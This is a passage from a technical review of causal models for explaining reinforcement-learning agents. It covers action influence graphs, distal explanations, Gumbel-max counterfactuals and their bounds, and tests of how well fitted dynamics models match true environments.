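| immediately | depots from 7 to 11, money from 505 to 330 |
| after 2 steps | barracks from 1 to 3, money from 330 to 465 |
| after 3 steps | barracks from 3 to 6, money from 465 to 430 |
| after 4 steps | marines from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6 |

(For the third row, the paper has money "decreasing" from 330 to 430. The starting value must be the 465 from the row above.)

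The arrows between these changes reflect the rules of the game. Barracks require at least one depot, marines come from barracks, the number of depots limits the number of marines, and every building or unit costs money. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent builds depots so that it can build barracks and have enough supplies for marines.

The first reason does not fit the numbers, because the agent already had seven depots and one is enough to permit barracks. The arrow from depots to barracks appears anyway because the influence weights depend on the action and not on the state. The second reason may be correct, depending on how close the agent was to its supply limit. Workers also count towards the limit, and the explanation doesn't give their number.

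The explanation attributes all these changes to the first action, although the agent also had to build the barracks and train the marines. If the agent would have had six marines after four steps even without the extra depots, the depots were not the reason for the reward. Checking this requires a second simulation with a different first action.

The minimally complete version is much shorter. It states that building depots will raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after four steps, for a reward of 6. It omits the barracks, so a reader who doesn't know StarCraft II can't tell how depots lead to marines. It also omits the number of depots, because Yu and colleagues begin their explanations with variables of the current state, whereas Madumal and colleagues begin with the variable that the action changes.

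LunarLander has so many types of reward that a chain with all of them would be hard to follow. Yu and colleagues choose two, those for getting closer to the target and for reducing the spacecraft's tilt. In the resulting four-step chain, the throttle settings first affect the horizontal and vertical velocity and the speed of rotation. These then affect the position and the angle, which determine the two rewards.

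This explains how a throttle setting has delayed effects. But Yu and colleagues write that the action "reduces (or increases)" the angle and the distance, and the arrows don't show which. A reader would need the simulated values to tell whether this setting brought the spacecraft closer to its target.

### Actions that enable other actions

Sometimes the most useful thing to know about an action is what it enables the agent to do next. Hilton and colleagues use the term opportunity chain for a sequence in which "A enables B and B causes C". For example, water from a storm enables ice to form on a road, and the ice causes an accident the next day. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to agents. Building barracks enables the agent to train marines, so training marines is the "distal action". Psychologists usually use "distal" for a remote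 past cause, but here it refers to a future action.

The idea came partly from a study in which people often mentioned future actions when they explained an agent's behaviour. Earlier experiments by Broekens and colleagues also support it. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, they found that the goal alone was the best explanation when a single action would achieve it. When the action was part of a longer sequence, people also valued hearing what the agent would do next.

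An agent trained without a model of its environment has no list of which actions enable which. The distal explanation model therefore predicts the later action with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the states and actions while the agent trains.
2. Collect sequences that finish with an action from the end of a causal chain, such as attacking.
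3. Train the network, which has one hidden layer of 10 units, to read a sequence of states and actions and predict the next action on the chain, along with its expected total reward.
4. When somebody asks about an action, run the network on the agent's recent history. Add the predicted action to the explanation only if it belongs to the current action's causal chain.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that trains a marine when the asker expected it to build barracks. The AIM's answer is that training a marine gives the agent more units, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The distal answer adds that the number of units is below the optimal 18 and that training a marine enables the agent to attack. Mentioning the attack makes it much clearer how having more units leads to enemy losses. However, the accompanying text gives the actual number of units as 10 and the counterfactual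 number as 5, and it does not explain where the 18 comes from.

The network's predictions also don't justify the word "enables". The network learns which action on the chain usually comes next, and an action can regularly follow another without depending on it. An agent can't train marines without barracks, but an agent with ten units can presumably attack already, and one more marine only makes the attack stronger. The check in step 4 removes predictions that are not on the causal chain, but it does not test whether the agent could have taken the later action without the earlier one.

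### What each answer would include

This table compares the methods on the same question by showing roughly what each would contribute to an explanation of the depots in Build-Marine, assuming that its graph and equations are correct.

| Form of answer | What it would include | What it would omit |
|---|---|---|
| complete explanation from an AIM | the path from depots through barracks and marines to the reward, with current values | the later actions, and how much each variable will change |
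| minimally complete explanation from an AIM | depots, marines and the reward | the barracks |
| contrastive explanation | the values that differ between building depots and the alternative | causes that both actions share |
| causal chain analysis | the simulated changes at each step | unlikely outcomes, and anything after the last step |
| distal explanation | the next action that depots are supposed to enable, and the goal | the size and timing of the effects |

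A beginner who asks about the depots probably needs to hear about the barracks, so the complete or distal explanation would help most. An experienced player already knows that barracks require a depot and is more likely to wonder why an agent with seven depots needs four more. A simulation of the same game without the extra depots would help that player more than any path through the graph.

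## Counterfactuals that transition data cannot settle

A fitted model can match every transition probability in an environment and still be wrong about what would have happened on a particular occasion. The vacuum's motor was one example, since the transition probabilities don't show whether the two cells share a noise term. Collecting more transitions does not help, because a model with a shared noise term and a model with separate ones predict the same transition probabilities.

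### The same coin or a reversed one

Suppose an agent has two actions, a and b, and each succeeds half the time. Let U be a fair coin that comes up 1 or 0, and let an outcome of 1 mean success. Two SCMs fit this environment:

- **Same coin:** outcome ← U under both actions.
- **Reversed coin:** outcome ← U under a, and 1 − U under b.

The agent takes action a and succeeds, so U = 1 in both models. Had it taken action b instead, it would certainly have succeeded in the same-coin model and failed in the reversed-coin model.

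No experiment on transitions can tell these models apart, because that would require the outcomes of both a and b for the same toss. Each step has only one action and one outcome, and the next step has a new toss. A researcher who tries each action a million times will find that each succeeds about half the time, as both models predict.

Anyone who controls a simulator can get both outcomes by saving the random-number generator's state and rerunning the step from that state with b. The result then depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. If the code counts a number below 0.5 as a success for a and a number above 0.5 as a success for b, the simulator has a reversed coin, though the programmer's choice may have been arbitrary.

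There are also models in between. For example, if each action has its own coin, b would have succeeded with probability one half. In general, let q be the probability that a toss makes both actions succeed. Any q from 0 to ½ fits the data, so the counterfactual chance of success, q divided by ½, can be anything from 0 to 1.

The models give the same averages. Over 1,000 steps on which the agent took a, both imply that b would have succeeded about 500 times, but they differ in which 500. More generally, Oberst and Sontag (2019) prove in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the counterfactual reward of a new policy, averaged over recorded episodes, equals its ordinary expected reward. The choice of SCM therefore matters only for questions about particular episodes.

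### Inferring the noise

The calculation behind a counterfactual has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened.
2. Change the action and leave the other equations alone.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise.

An ordinary prediction skips the first step and draws new noise. When several noise values fit what happened, the first step gives a probability for each of them, and the counterfactual is a probability too:

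P(s̃′ would have followed) = P(noise that produces both s′ and s̃′) / P(s′ | s, a).

Here s′ is the state that followed the real action, and s̃′ is a state that might have followed the alternative. In the coin case, the numerator for "b would have succeeded" is ½ with the same coin and 0 with the reversed coin, while the denominator is ½ in both.

For a whole episode, a program repeats this at every step. If the alternative policy starts with the same actions as the recorded one, the counterfactual episode matches the record until the actions diverge. A new simulation from the same starting state could differ from the record as early as the first step.

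In a deterministic environment, there is no noise to infer, and the fitted equations give the counterfactual directly. The equations also determine it when only one of the two outcomes is certain. If b always succeeds, it would have succeeded this time. If a always succeeds, its success gives no information about the noise, so the counterfactual for b is the same as the ordinary prediction.

The calculation also works when noise is simply added to a prediction:

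next value = f(state, action) + U.

Suppose the model predicts 3.0 for the action taken and the observed value is 3.4, so the noise must have been 0.4. If the model predicts 2.0 for the alternative action, the counterfactual value is 2.4. This works because each outcome corresponds to exactly one noise value. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) calls SCMs with this property bijective and proves that, under some further assumptions, their counterfactuals are identifiable.

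The counterfactual answer depends on those further assumptions. If the noise is as likely to be 0.4 as −0.4, a model that subtracts it under the alternative action fits the transitions equally well and gives 1.6 instead of 2.4. Data can show that the noise has the same spread under both actions, but not that a step with positive noise under one action would also have had positive noise under the other.

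### Choosing a model by its stability

Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes settle such a counterfactual. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee, 2021) gives an example from epidemiology, in which a risk factor raises the chance of a disease from one third to two thirds. Two models match these probabilities exactly but disagree about a person who has the disease without having been exposed. In one model, this person would have had a one-half chance of being healthy if exposed, while in the other the person would still have had the disease. An epidemiologist who believes that the risk factor never prevents the disease can reject the first model.

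This belief is an example of monotonicity, the assumption that an action which makes success more likely overall never turns a success into a failure. With two actions and two outcomes, monotonicity fixes the counterfactual probabilities. State transitions usually have more than two outcomes, so Oberst and Sontag propose a more general assumption called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i happened. Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the probabilities of outcomes i and j under the real action, and pᵢ′ and pⱼ′ their probabilities under the alternative. If

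pᵢ′ / pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′ / pⱼ,

then the outcome would not have been j. In other words, the outcome changes to j only if the alternative action favours j relative to what happened.

Their four-outcome example shows what this rules out.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the real action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

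A common way to draw such an outcome is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into sections whose lengths equal the outcomes' probabilities, then choose the outcome whose section contains a random number. Suppose outcome 2 happened, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, the same number gives outcome 3 if the sections are in numerical order, but outcome 4 if outcome 4 comes before outcome 3. The order is arbitrary and doesn't affect the transition probabilities. Stability rules out outcome 3, because the alternative made it less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

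The Gumbel-max SCM satisfies this assumption. It has a separate noise term gⱼ for each possible outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total:

outcome ← the j with the largest log P(j | state, action) + gⱼ.

Each gⱼ comes from a standard Gumbel distribution, which a program can sample as −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then selected with exactly its specified probability. The formula therefore works with any table of transition probabilities, and a researcher can add it after fitting the model. To infer the noise, a program can draw many sets of Gumbel values and keep those that produce the observed outcome.

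In the coin case, the log-probabilities are all equal, so a success means that success had the larger noise term. Action b has the same probabilities and the same noise, so the outcome is again success. The Gumbel-max SCM gives the same answer as the same-coin model. So does any other model that satisfies stability, because b doesn't make failure more likely relative to success.

### Objections to the Gumbel-max convention

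The stability assumption rules out the reversed coin, but a real environment may contain one. Suppose a hidden switch opens one of two doors at random and closes the other, and a and b are attempts to go through the left and right doors. Each action would still succeed half the time in the data, but the Gumbel-max SCM would give the wrong counterfactual every time. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot distinguish their mechanism from others with the same probabilities.

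Stability also doesn't uniquely determine the Gumbel-max SCM. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other mechanism that satisfied it for every set of probabilities, but later work found some, according to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). That paper defends using Gumbel-max with a classic theory of choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a chooser adds noise to the value of each option and takes the highest. It argues that this theory makes Gumbel-max the natural mechanism for a language model choosing a word. The argument is weaker for an environment, where outcomes depend on things like a suction motor, which doesn't compare options.

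Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, show that the Gumbel-max SCM changes outcomes more often than necessary. In the four-outcome example, outcome 2 is equally likely under both actions, so a compatible model could always keep it. By their formula, the Gumbel-max SCM keeps it only 77 per cent of the time and otherwise changes it to outcome 4. They also prove that no single mechanism can keep outcomes as often as possible for every pair of distributions. They suggest instead training the mechanism for a particular purpose, such as reducing the variance of an estimated treatment effect. This is sensible for estimating averages, but a mechanism that reduces variance is no more likely to be the true one.

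The results also depend on how the researcher labels the outcomes. Suppose the next state in the coin case also records which action the agent took. "Success after a" and "success after b" are then different outcomes with separate noise terms, and the counterfactual chance that b would have succeeded drops from 100 to 50 per cent. Similarly, in the vacuum world, the next states after sucking in cell 1 and in cell 2 differ in position, so they share no noise terms. After a failure in cell 1, the Gumbel-max SCM gives a 90 per cent chance of success in cell 2, although the broken motor makes the true chance 0. Stability does not prevent this, because it applies only to outcomes that were possible under the real action.

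### Bounds over all compatible models

A researcher can avoid choosing an SCM by reporting the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities among all those that fit the transitions. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, show how to calculate these bounds. They start from a method that treats each noise value as a complete list of what would happen next for every state and action. The vacuum world has 24 state-action pairs and 8 possible next states, which makes 8²⁴, or about 5 × 10²¹, lists. An SCM assigns a probability to each list, and searching over all these assignments is hopeless. But Lally and colleagues prove that the search has a simple solution. Let p be the probability that the real action had of producing what happened, and q the probability that the alternative has of producing the outcome in question. Without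 further assumptions, the bounds are

- lowest: (p + q − 1) / p, or 0 if this is negative;
- highest: q / p, or 1 if this is larger.

| What happened | Counterfactual | p | q | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| success under a | b would have succeeded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| the vacuum cleaned cell 1 | it would have cleaned cell 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 1 |
| the vacuum failed in cell 1 | it would have cleaned cell 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

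The last two rows come from the same motor. After a success, the data nearly determine the counterfactual, but after a failure they don't constrain it. Failures are rare, so the few noise values that produce them could have almost any effect in the counterfactual case. This is unfortunate for explanations, because people mostly ask counterfactual questions after a rare failure.

Adding assumptions can tighten the bounds. Assuming stability, for example, makes both bounds for the coin 1. Lally and colleagues also assume what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and an outcome that was possible but didn't happen cannot become more likely. They introduce it because of a small example in which the Gumbel-max SCM shifts two probabilities from 40 and 60 per cent to 35 and 65, although the observation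 gave no reason to favour either outcome. Monotonicity keeps them at 40 and 60. It is another untestable assumption, but a user can remove it without changing the rest of the method.

These assumptions help more in some cases than in others. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) finds that stability and a version of monotonicity often make bounds much tighter, but in Lally and colleagues' environments, the average distance between the bounds hardly changed.

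| Environment | No assumptions | Stability | Stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| GridWorld, less predictable | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |

Lally and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions do not exclude too many models. But the averages leave out transitions whose highest probability is 0, and stability works by setting probabilities to 0, so the table probably understates the effect of stability. The difference between the two GridWorlds is much larger than the effect of any assumption. In the less predictable one, counterfactual probabilities are uncertain, on average, by more than half the possible range.

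They also use the bounds to find policies that would have done well even under the least favourable SCM. In Frozen Lake, the worst-case reward averaged 37.3 for these policies and 2.6 for policies based on the Gumbel-max SCM. This comparison favours their method because it is designed for the worst case. On one bad sepsis episode, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

These calculations assume that the transition probabilities are known. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) drop this assumption and give each estimated probability a confidence interval. One of their experiments shows how much of the uncertainty comes from limited data. They recorded 100 GridWorld episodes under a poor policy and calculated bounds on the total reward that a better policy would have earned in those episodes.

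| Basis for the transition probabilities | Average lowest reward | Average highest reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated paths | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 simulated paths | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 simulated paths | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

A hundred times more data removes most of the uncertainty that data can remove. The remaining gap of 138 comes entirely from not knowing the SCM, and no number of further transitions would close it.

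The 2026 method can also find the fewest changes to a recorded episode that would have led to a chosen result under every compatible model. In one GridWorld episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most cases but would never have got it to the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal more than 60 per cent of the time. The Gumbel-max SCM often underestimates how many changes are needed, so an explanation based on it could attribute the result to a single action even though changing that action might not have been enough.

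### What the fitted equations support

Because Yu and colleagues' equations have no noise terms, a perfectly trained network would return only a probability of one half for each action in the coin case. The same-coin and reversed-coin models both fit this output, so the network can't carry out the first step of the counterfactual calculation. It gives the probabilities of b's outcomes but can't determine which outcome b would have produced this time.

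Adding noise to the network afterwards requires the same choice as before about how the noise under one action relates to the noise under another. Suppose the network predicts 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the action taken, and 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the alternative. The observed value is 3.4, two standard deviations above the prediction. If the alternative would also have come out two standard deviations above its prediction, its value would have been 3.0. If it would have come out two below, its value would have been 1.0. If the noise is independent across the two actions, the best guess is still 2.0. The network's output is compatible with all three assumptions. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) works through the first and third for models with hidden states.

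The simulated chains that Yu and colleagues call "counterfactual" are predictions about an intervention. They also allow recorded data to replace the simulation for the action the agent took, which can make bad luck look like a bad decision. Suppose actions a and b each succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the agent took a, which happened to fail. Comparing that recorded failure with the most likely result of b would make b look better, although the two are equally good. Simulating both actions avoids this error.

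Many explanations need only such predictions. An agent chooses before the noise takes effect, so its choice cannot depend on how the noise turns out. "Why did the agent choose a?" and "Why not b?" are therefore questions about what each action could be expected to do. Bareinboim and colleagues classify "why" questions and explanation as counterfactual, which is too strict for questions about a choice. Their classification is right for their example, whether hard braking prevented an accident, because that question is about the outcome of one event.

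Explanations that assign blame or credit for an outcome need the stronger claim. Oberst and Sontag mention medical malpractice cases, in which the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's mistake. Similarly, an investigator must know both the SCM and the noise on that occasion to call an action the actual cause of a crash. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) divides responsibility among several agents and shows how to calculate it with Gumbel-max SCMs. Each agent's share of the blame may then depend on the choice of a Gumbel-max SCM, which is a convention that nobody can test.

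A conventional choice is easier to defend when the counterfactual only suggests which cases to review. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the model. Standard evaluation methods and the average over Gumbel-max counterfactuals wrongly rated a new treatment policy as better than the old one. But the counterfactuals also identified the 10 per cent of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The record of one such patient showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A reviewer could confirm from the record that the model was flawed because it lacked these variables, without knowing whether the patient would have lived.

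## How closely fitted models match the true dynamics

Transition data can show whether a model's ordinary predictions are right, but not what would have happened on a past occasion. Researchers test these predictions in several ways, and a model can pass the easier tests while being wrong about things an explanation depends on.

### Predicting the next step

The easiest test compares the model's prediction for the next step with what happened. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test in Study E, the last of its five experiments. The researchers trained agents on CartPole and LunarLander for 50,000 steps and fitted a model of each environment alongside. The correlation between predicted and actual next values was 0.9997 in CartPole and 0.994 in LunarLander. The researchers conclude that the model can reliably predict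 what would have happened after a different action.

The model presented as a structural causal model has no causal graph. It is a single neural network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, that takes the whole state and the action and returns the whole next state. Every input can affect every output, and there is no noise term. This is an ordinary dynamics model, so its accuracy is not evidence that anyone has identified the correct causal links.

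The correlations also need a baseline. Suppose a model always predicts that nothing will change. If a variable's spread stays the same over time, the correlation between its successive values is

r = 1 − d² / (2σ²),

where σ is the variable's standard deviation and d is the typical (root-mean-square) change in one step. A typical change of 11 per cent of the standard deviation gives 0.994, the same as the LunarLander score. To reach the CartPole score of 0.9997, the change would have to be about 2.4 per cent.

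CartPole's steps last a fiftieth of a second, so some of its variables change very little in one step. A cart moving at 0.5 units per second covers 0.01 units. If the recorded positions have a standard deviation of 0.5, predicting no change gives a correlation of 0.9998. Each push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so with the same standard deviation, predicting no change in velocity would give a correlation of only 0.92. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report one correlation for each environment and no such baseline, so it is hard to tell how much the network learned about the effects of pushing.

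A model that predicts no change is useless for explanation, since it gives the same result for every action. Scoring the predicted changes would be more informative than scoring the predicted values. Scoring the predicted difference between two actions would be better still, because "why not" questions are about that difference.

The other measures in Study E have similar problems. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues rate a variable's importance by how strongly the predicted next state responds to a small change in it. They count low variation in these ratings between similar states as a success, and report a variance of 0.003 in CartPole, compared with 0.076 for random ratings. But the ratings of a model that always predicts no change would not vary at all. In LunarLander, horizontal position got the highest rating, which they consider correct because landing requires the right horizontal position.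 That reason concerns the task rather than the dynamics. In flight, horizontal position affects no other variable at the next step, so it should rank low.

Nam and colleagues describe a related shortcut in models of interacting objects, which can predict each object from its own motion without learning how the objects affect one another. Such a model would predict well until two objects collide.

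### Recovering the true graph

One-step prediction is also a poor way to find false arrows, because an unnecessary input does little harm to a well-trained equation. Yu and colleagues prove that adding parents to a variable never makes such an equation's predictions worse on average. Researchers can check the arrows only in an environment whose true graph they already know.

Yu and colleagues built one with five state variables and four actions, numbered 0 to 3:

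- x₁′ = x₁ + noise with a mean of 1
- x₂′ = x₁ under action 0, or x₂ under the other actions, + noise
- x₃′ = x₃ + x₁, x₂, 5 or 10 (under actions 0, 1, 2 and 3) + noise
- x₄′ = 0.1x₃ + 0.9x₄ + noise
- τ′ = τ + 10, 20, 5 or 5 (under actions 0, 1, 2 and 3)

The equations produce many misleading correlations. For example, x₁ and τ both grow with time, so each helps predict the other although neither affects the other.

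Five inputs, five outputs and four actions allow 100 possible arrows between state variables, of which 26 exist. The last two rows of this table show the scores of two trivial guesses, with every possible arrow weighted equally.

| Method | Possible arrows classified correctly |
|---|---|
| independence tests, then attention weights | 99.3% |
| a separate search for each action | 97.0% |
| attention weights alone | 90.0% |
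| guess: every variable depends only on itself | 92% |
| guess: no arrows at all | 74% |

By this count, attention alone did slightly worse than the guess that every variable depends only on itself. The two methods that use independence tests clearly beat both guesses. Three errors in 100 can still matter, because if all three were missing arrows, the separate searches would have missed about one in nine of the true arrows.

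The false links that attention produces are also easy to believe. Besides linking supply depots to game time, the attention-only model of Build-Marine heavily weighted game time as an influence on money when the agent builds barracks. Yu and colleagues explain that money usually accumulates as the game goes on.

The 99.3 per cent figure comes from a small environment with simple equations, and it may not carry over to a game. One reason is the cut-off for accepting an arrow, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues set separately for each environment in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022). Researchers can tell which cut-off works best only if they know the true graph.

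A correct graph also does not determine the equations. A model of the vacuum world could have every arrow right and still incorrectly set the motor's reliability at 50 per cent.

### Errors that grow during a rollout

Causal chains usually cover several steps, and each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and the environment's dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L. If eₖ is the error after k steps, then

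eₖ₊₁ ≤ L × eₖ + ε.

Starting from no error and applying this repeatedly gives

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1) / (L − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.01 after one step, 0.021 after two and 0.033 after three. After 20 steps it is 0.01 × (6.73 − 1) / 0.1, or about 0.57, which is 57 times the error of a single step. (For L = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but the sum is simply kε.)

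| Growth factor L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

The growth factor depends on the environment, so models of two different environments can have the same one-step accuracy but stay useful for very different numbers of steps. Errors shrink for a hanging pendulum with friction, which swings back towards rest, but grow for an upright pole, which falls away from the vertical ever faster. For CartPole's pole, the physics gives a factor of about 1.08 per step, and 20 steps last 0.4 seconds.

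These are worst cases. Errors in different directions partly cancel, and when a program simulates two actions with the same model, some errors affect both simulations equally. But if the two simulations end 0.5 apart and each could be wrong by 0.57, they do not reliably show which action was better.

Yu and colleagues present causal chains of four steps and use rollouts of at most ten steps for training. In Build-Marine, four steps are four decisions about what to build, which is a substantial part of a plan. LunarLander runs at 50 steps per second, so its four-step chain covers less than a tenth of a second of flight. Errors have little time to grow in that span, but the chain also ends long before the landing. Yu and colleagues do not measure the error of longer rollouts, and their one-step training objective does not directly control it.

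In an environment with randomness, even a perfect model will often fail to match a single recorded future. The vacuum's motor works nine times out of ten, so the most likely rollout of ten attempts has no failures, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 per cent. Comparing that rollout with one recorded episode would therefore count chance motor failures as errors in the model. A fair test compares the distribution of many simulated futures with the distribution of recorded ones.

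### New policies and altered environments

A "why not" question is about an action that the agent rarely or never takes in that situation, so the model has to be accurate for cases that are rare or missing in its training data. Ghosh tested this by training models of agents that have to coordinate on demonstrations, then having the models predict what would happen under an adversarial policy, which behaves very differently. Prediction error fell as the demonstrations included more random actions, by a factor of up to about 100 in a navigation task.

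Models with more accurate graphs also made better predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but the graphs themselves contributed little. Training data with more random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. When Ghosh pooled 1,240 trained models and compared only those whose training data had the same amount of randomness, the correlation was about zero. A model with no graph also predicted as well as one with a graph when both learned from the same data.

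The graph did help when information was missing. In a task where agents have to open two doors in the right order, Ghosh stretched the room and let the agents see only part of it. The main model with a graph had 0.53 times the error of the model without one. Two other models that used the same graph had 0.76 and 0.80 times that error, so part of the improvement must come from other differences between the models.

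Training on random actions did not prepare the models for every kind of change. Ghosh tested the models on altered layouts without retraining them, and divided each model's error by its error on the original layout. When the new layout rearranged the space, the median ratio was 1.9 for models trained on almost no random actions and 5.3 for models trained almost entirely on them. Ghosh attributes the increase to random actions exploring only the original space. Part of it may come from the ratio itself, because a lower error on the original layout gives a higher ratio for the same error on the new one.

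In another layout, Ghosh changed only a transition rule, and the error stayed about the same. Ghosh takes this to mean that the failures elsewhere came from unfamiliar locations rather than from a fragile model of the dynamics. However, a model with fixed weights cannot adjust to a new rule, so the similar error more likely means that the rule made little difference to the transitions in the test.

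Knowing the right variables in advance can have a much larger effect. In another experiment, da Costa Cunha and colleagues gave CartPole agents the four normal state variables and eight extra ones that revealed the best action during training but became noise in the test. An agent that used all 12 variables scored 416 in training and 15 in the test, whereas an agent that used only the normal four scored 500 in both. The researchers chose which variables to hide, so the result shows that a correct graph is valuable, but not that a program can find one. The result also concerns the policy's inputs, not a fitted model of the dynamics.

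### Training an agent on the model

Training an agent on a model is a harder test of the model than any of these predictions, because if the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, training will steer the policy towards that error. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether their sparse model was good enough for training in CartPole, Build-Marine and two versions of LunarLander.

They compared the sparse model with two dense models, in which every input can be used to predict every output. One was an ordinary neural network, and the other was their own attention network with a full graph. Agents trained on the sparse model learned about as well as those trained on the dense models in all four environments. They learned faster than agents trained without a model in CartPole and in the LunarLander version with discrete actions, and they reached higher scores in Build-Marine. In LunarLander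 with continuous throttles, they scored about the same as agents without a model but learned more steadily.

This suggests that the sparse graph left out little that the agents needed, even though the model was designed for explanation. The result is weaker evidence that the model was correct. The Build-Marine model had no arrow from workers to money, yet training with it still led to better scores than training without a model.

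Many errors do no harm in training because a policy depends only on which action comes out best. If the motor's reliability were 60 per cent in the vacuum's model instead of 90, the best policy would be the same, but an explanation that quoted the chance of success would be wrong.

The training procedure also protects the agent from some of the model's errors. Yu and colleagues lengthened the rollouts from one step to five in CartPole and LunarLander, and from five steps to ten in Build-Marine. They used an ensemble of five models, and the agent collected new data from the real environment in every round. Because they supplied the reward and the rule for ending an episode, the CartPole model had to predict only how the cart and pole move.

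*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy* reports that agents trained on sparse polynomial models can eventually perform about as well as agents trained without a model. It also reports that these models need fewer parameters and less data than leading model-based methods. These claims apply to systems with physics-like dynamics, where it is reasonable to guess that a few polynomial terms can describe the dynamics.

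Zolman and colleagues likewise present SINDy-RL as a way to train policies quickly when data are hard to obtain. In their cart-and-pole example, an agent can learn to balance the pole even though the fitted equation has spurious terms for the cart's position on the rail, but a reader who takes the equation as an explanation would learn something false about the physics.

### Testing the assumption of sparse dynamics

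All these sparse models assume that each variable depends on only a few others. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption in environments they designed. For example, Yu and colleagues built an environment in which 74 of the 100 possible arrows do not exist. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues instead measured the dependencies in eight standard robot tasks from the MuJoCo Playground collection.

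They did not have to fit a model to do this, because the simulator can calculate derivatives of its own transition function. For each step, they obtained the Jacobian, a table with one entry for each pair of a current variable and a next variable:

Jⱼᵢ = ∂(next value of variable j) / ∂(current value of variable i).

The entry is the rate at which the next value of j changes when the current value of i changes slightly. If there is no arrow from i to j, the entry must be zero in every state. A zero in one state does not rule out an arrow, because i may affect j in other states.

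Pandaram and colleagues trained agents for each task, added noise to encourage exploration, and recorded a million steps with the best agent. They counted an entry as zero if its size was below 10⁻¹². The table shows how many entries between state variables were zero at every recorded step.

| Task | State variables | Entries that were always zero |
|---|---|---|
| BallInCup | 8 | 0 of 64 |
| CartpoleBalance | 4 | 0 of 16 |
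| FingerSpin | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| FingerTurnEasy | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| CheetahRun | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| WalkerRun | 18 | 17 of 324 (5.25%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 | 16 | 30 of 256 (11.72%) |
| ReacherHard | 4 | 3 of 16 (18.75%) |

Every action variable affected every state variable at some point. The figures for state variables are upper limits on how sparse the true graphs are, since an entry that was zero throughout the recordings might be nonzero in a state the agents never reached. Pandaram and colleagues conclude that sparsity across all states is rare in these tasks. A robot's joints form a single mechanism, so moving one joint tends to accelerate the others immediately.

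The few permanent zeros probably arise because a robot's position or direction often doesn't affect how it moves. A running robot behaves the same wherever it is on a flat track, so its horizontal position affects only itself. With 18 variables, that gives 17 zeros. The swimmer has two position coordinates and 16 variables, which gives 2 × 15 = 30. For the reacher, a two-jointed arm, the direction of the whole arm would account for the three zeros. By the same reasoning, the cart and pole should have three zeros, but it has none, perhaps because the cart's position matters at the ends of its rail.

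The threshold of 10⁻¹² is very strict, which makes the result less damaging for sparse models than it appears. In CartpoleBalance, for example, a push affects the cart's position within the same step. In SINDy-RL's equations for a similar cart, a push of size 1 changes the velocity by about 0.09 in a hundredth of a second, so it could move the cart by only about 0.001 in that step. SINDy-RL's cut-off of 0.007 would remove an effect this small with hardly any loss of accuracy. A graph that is dense by the standard of exact zeros can still have only a few arrows that matter, but the count of zeros does not show how often this happens.

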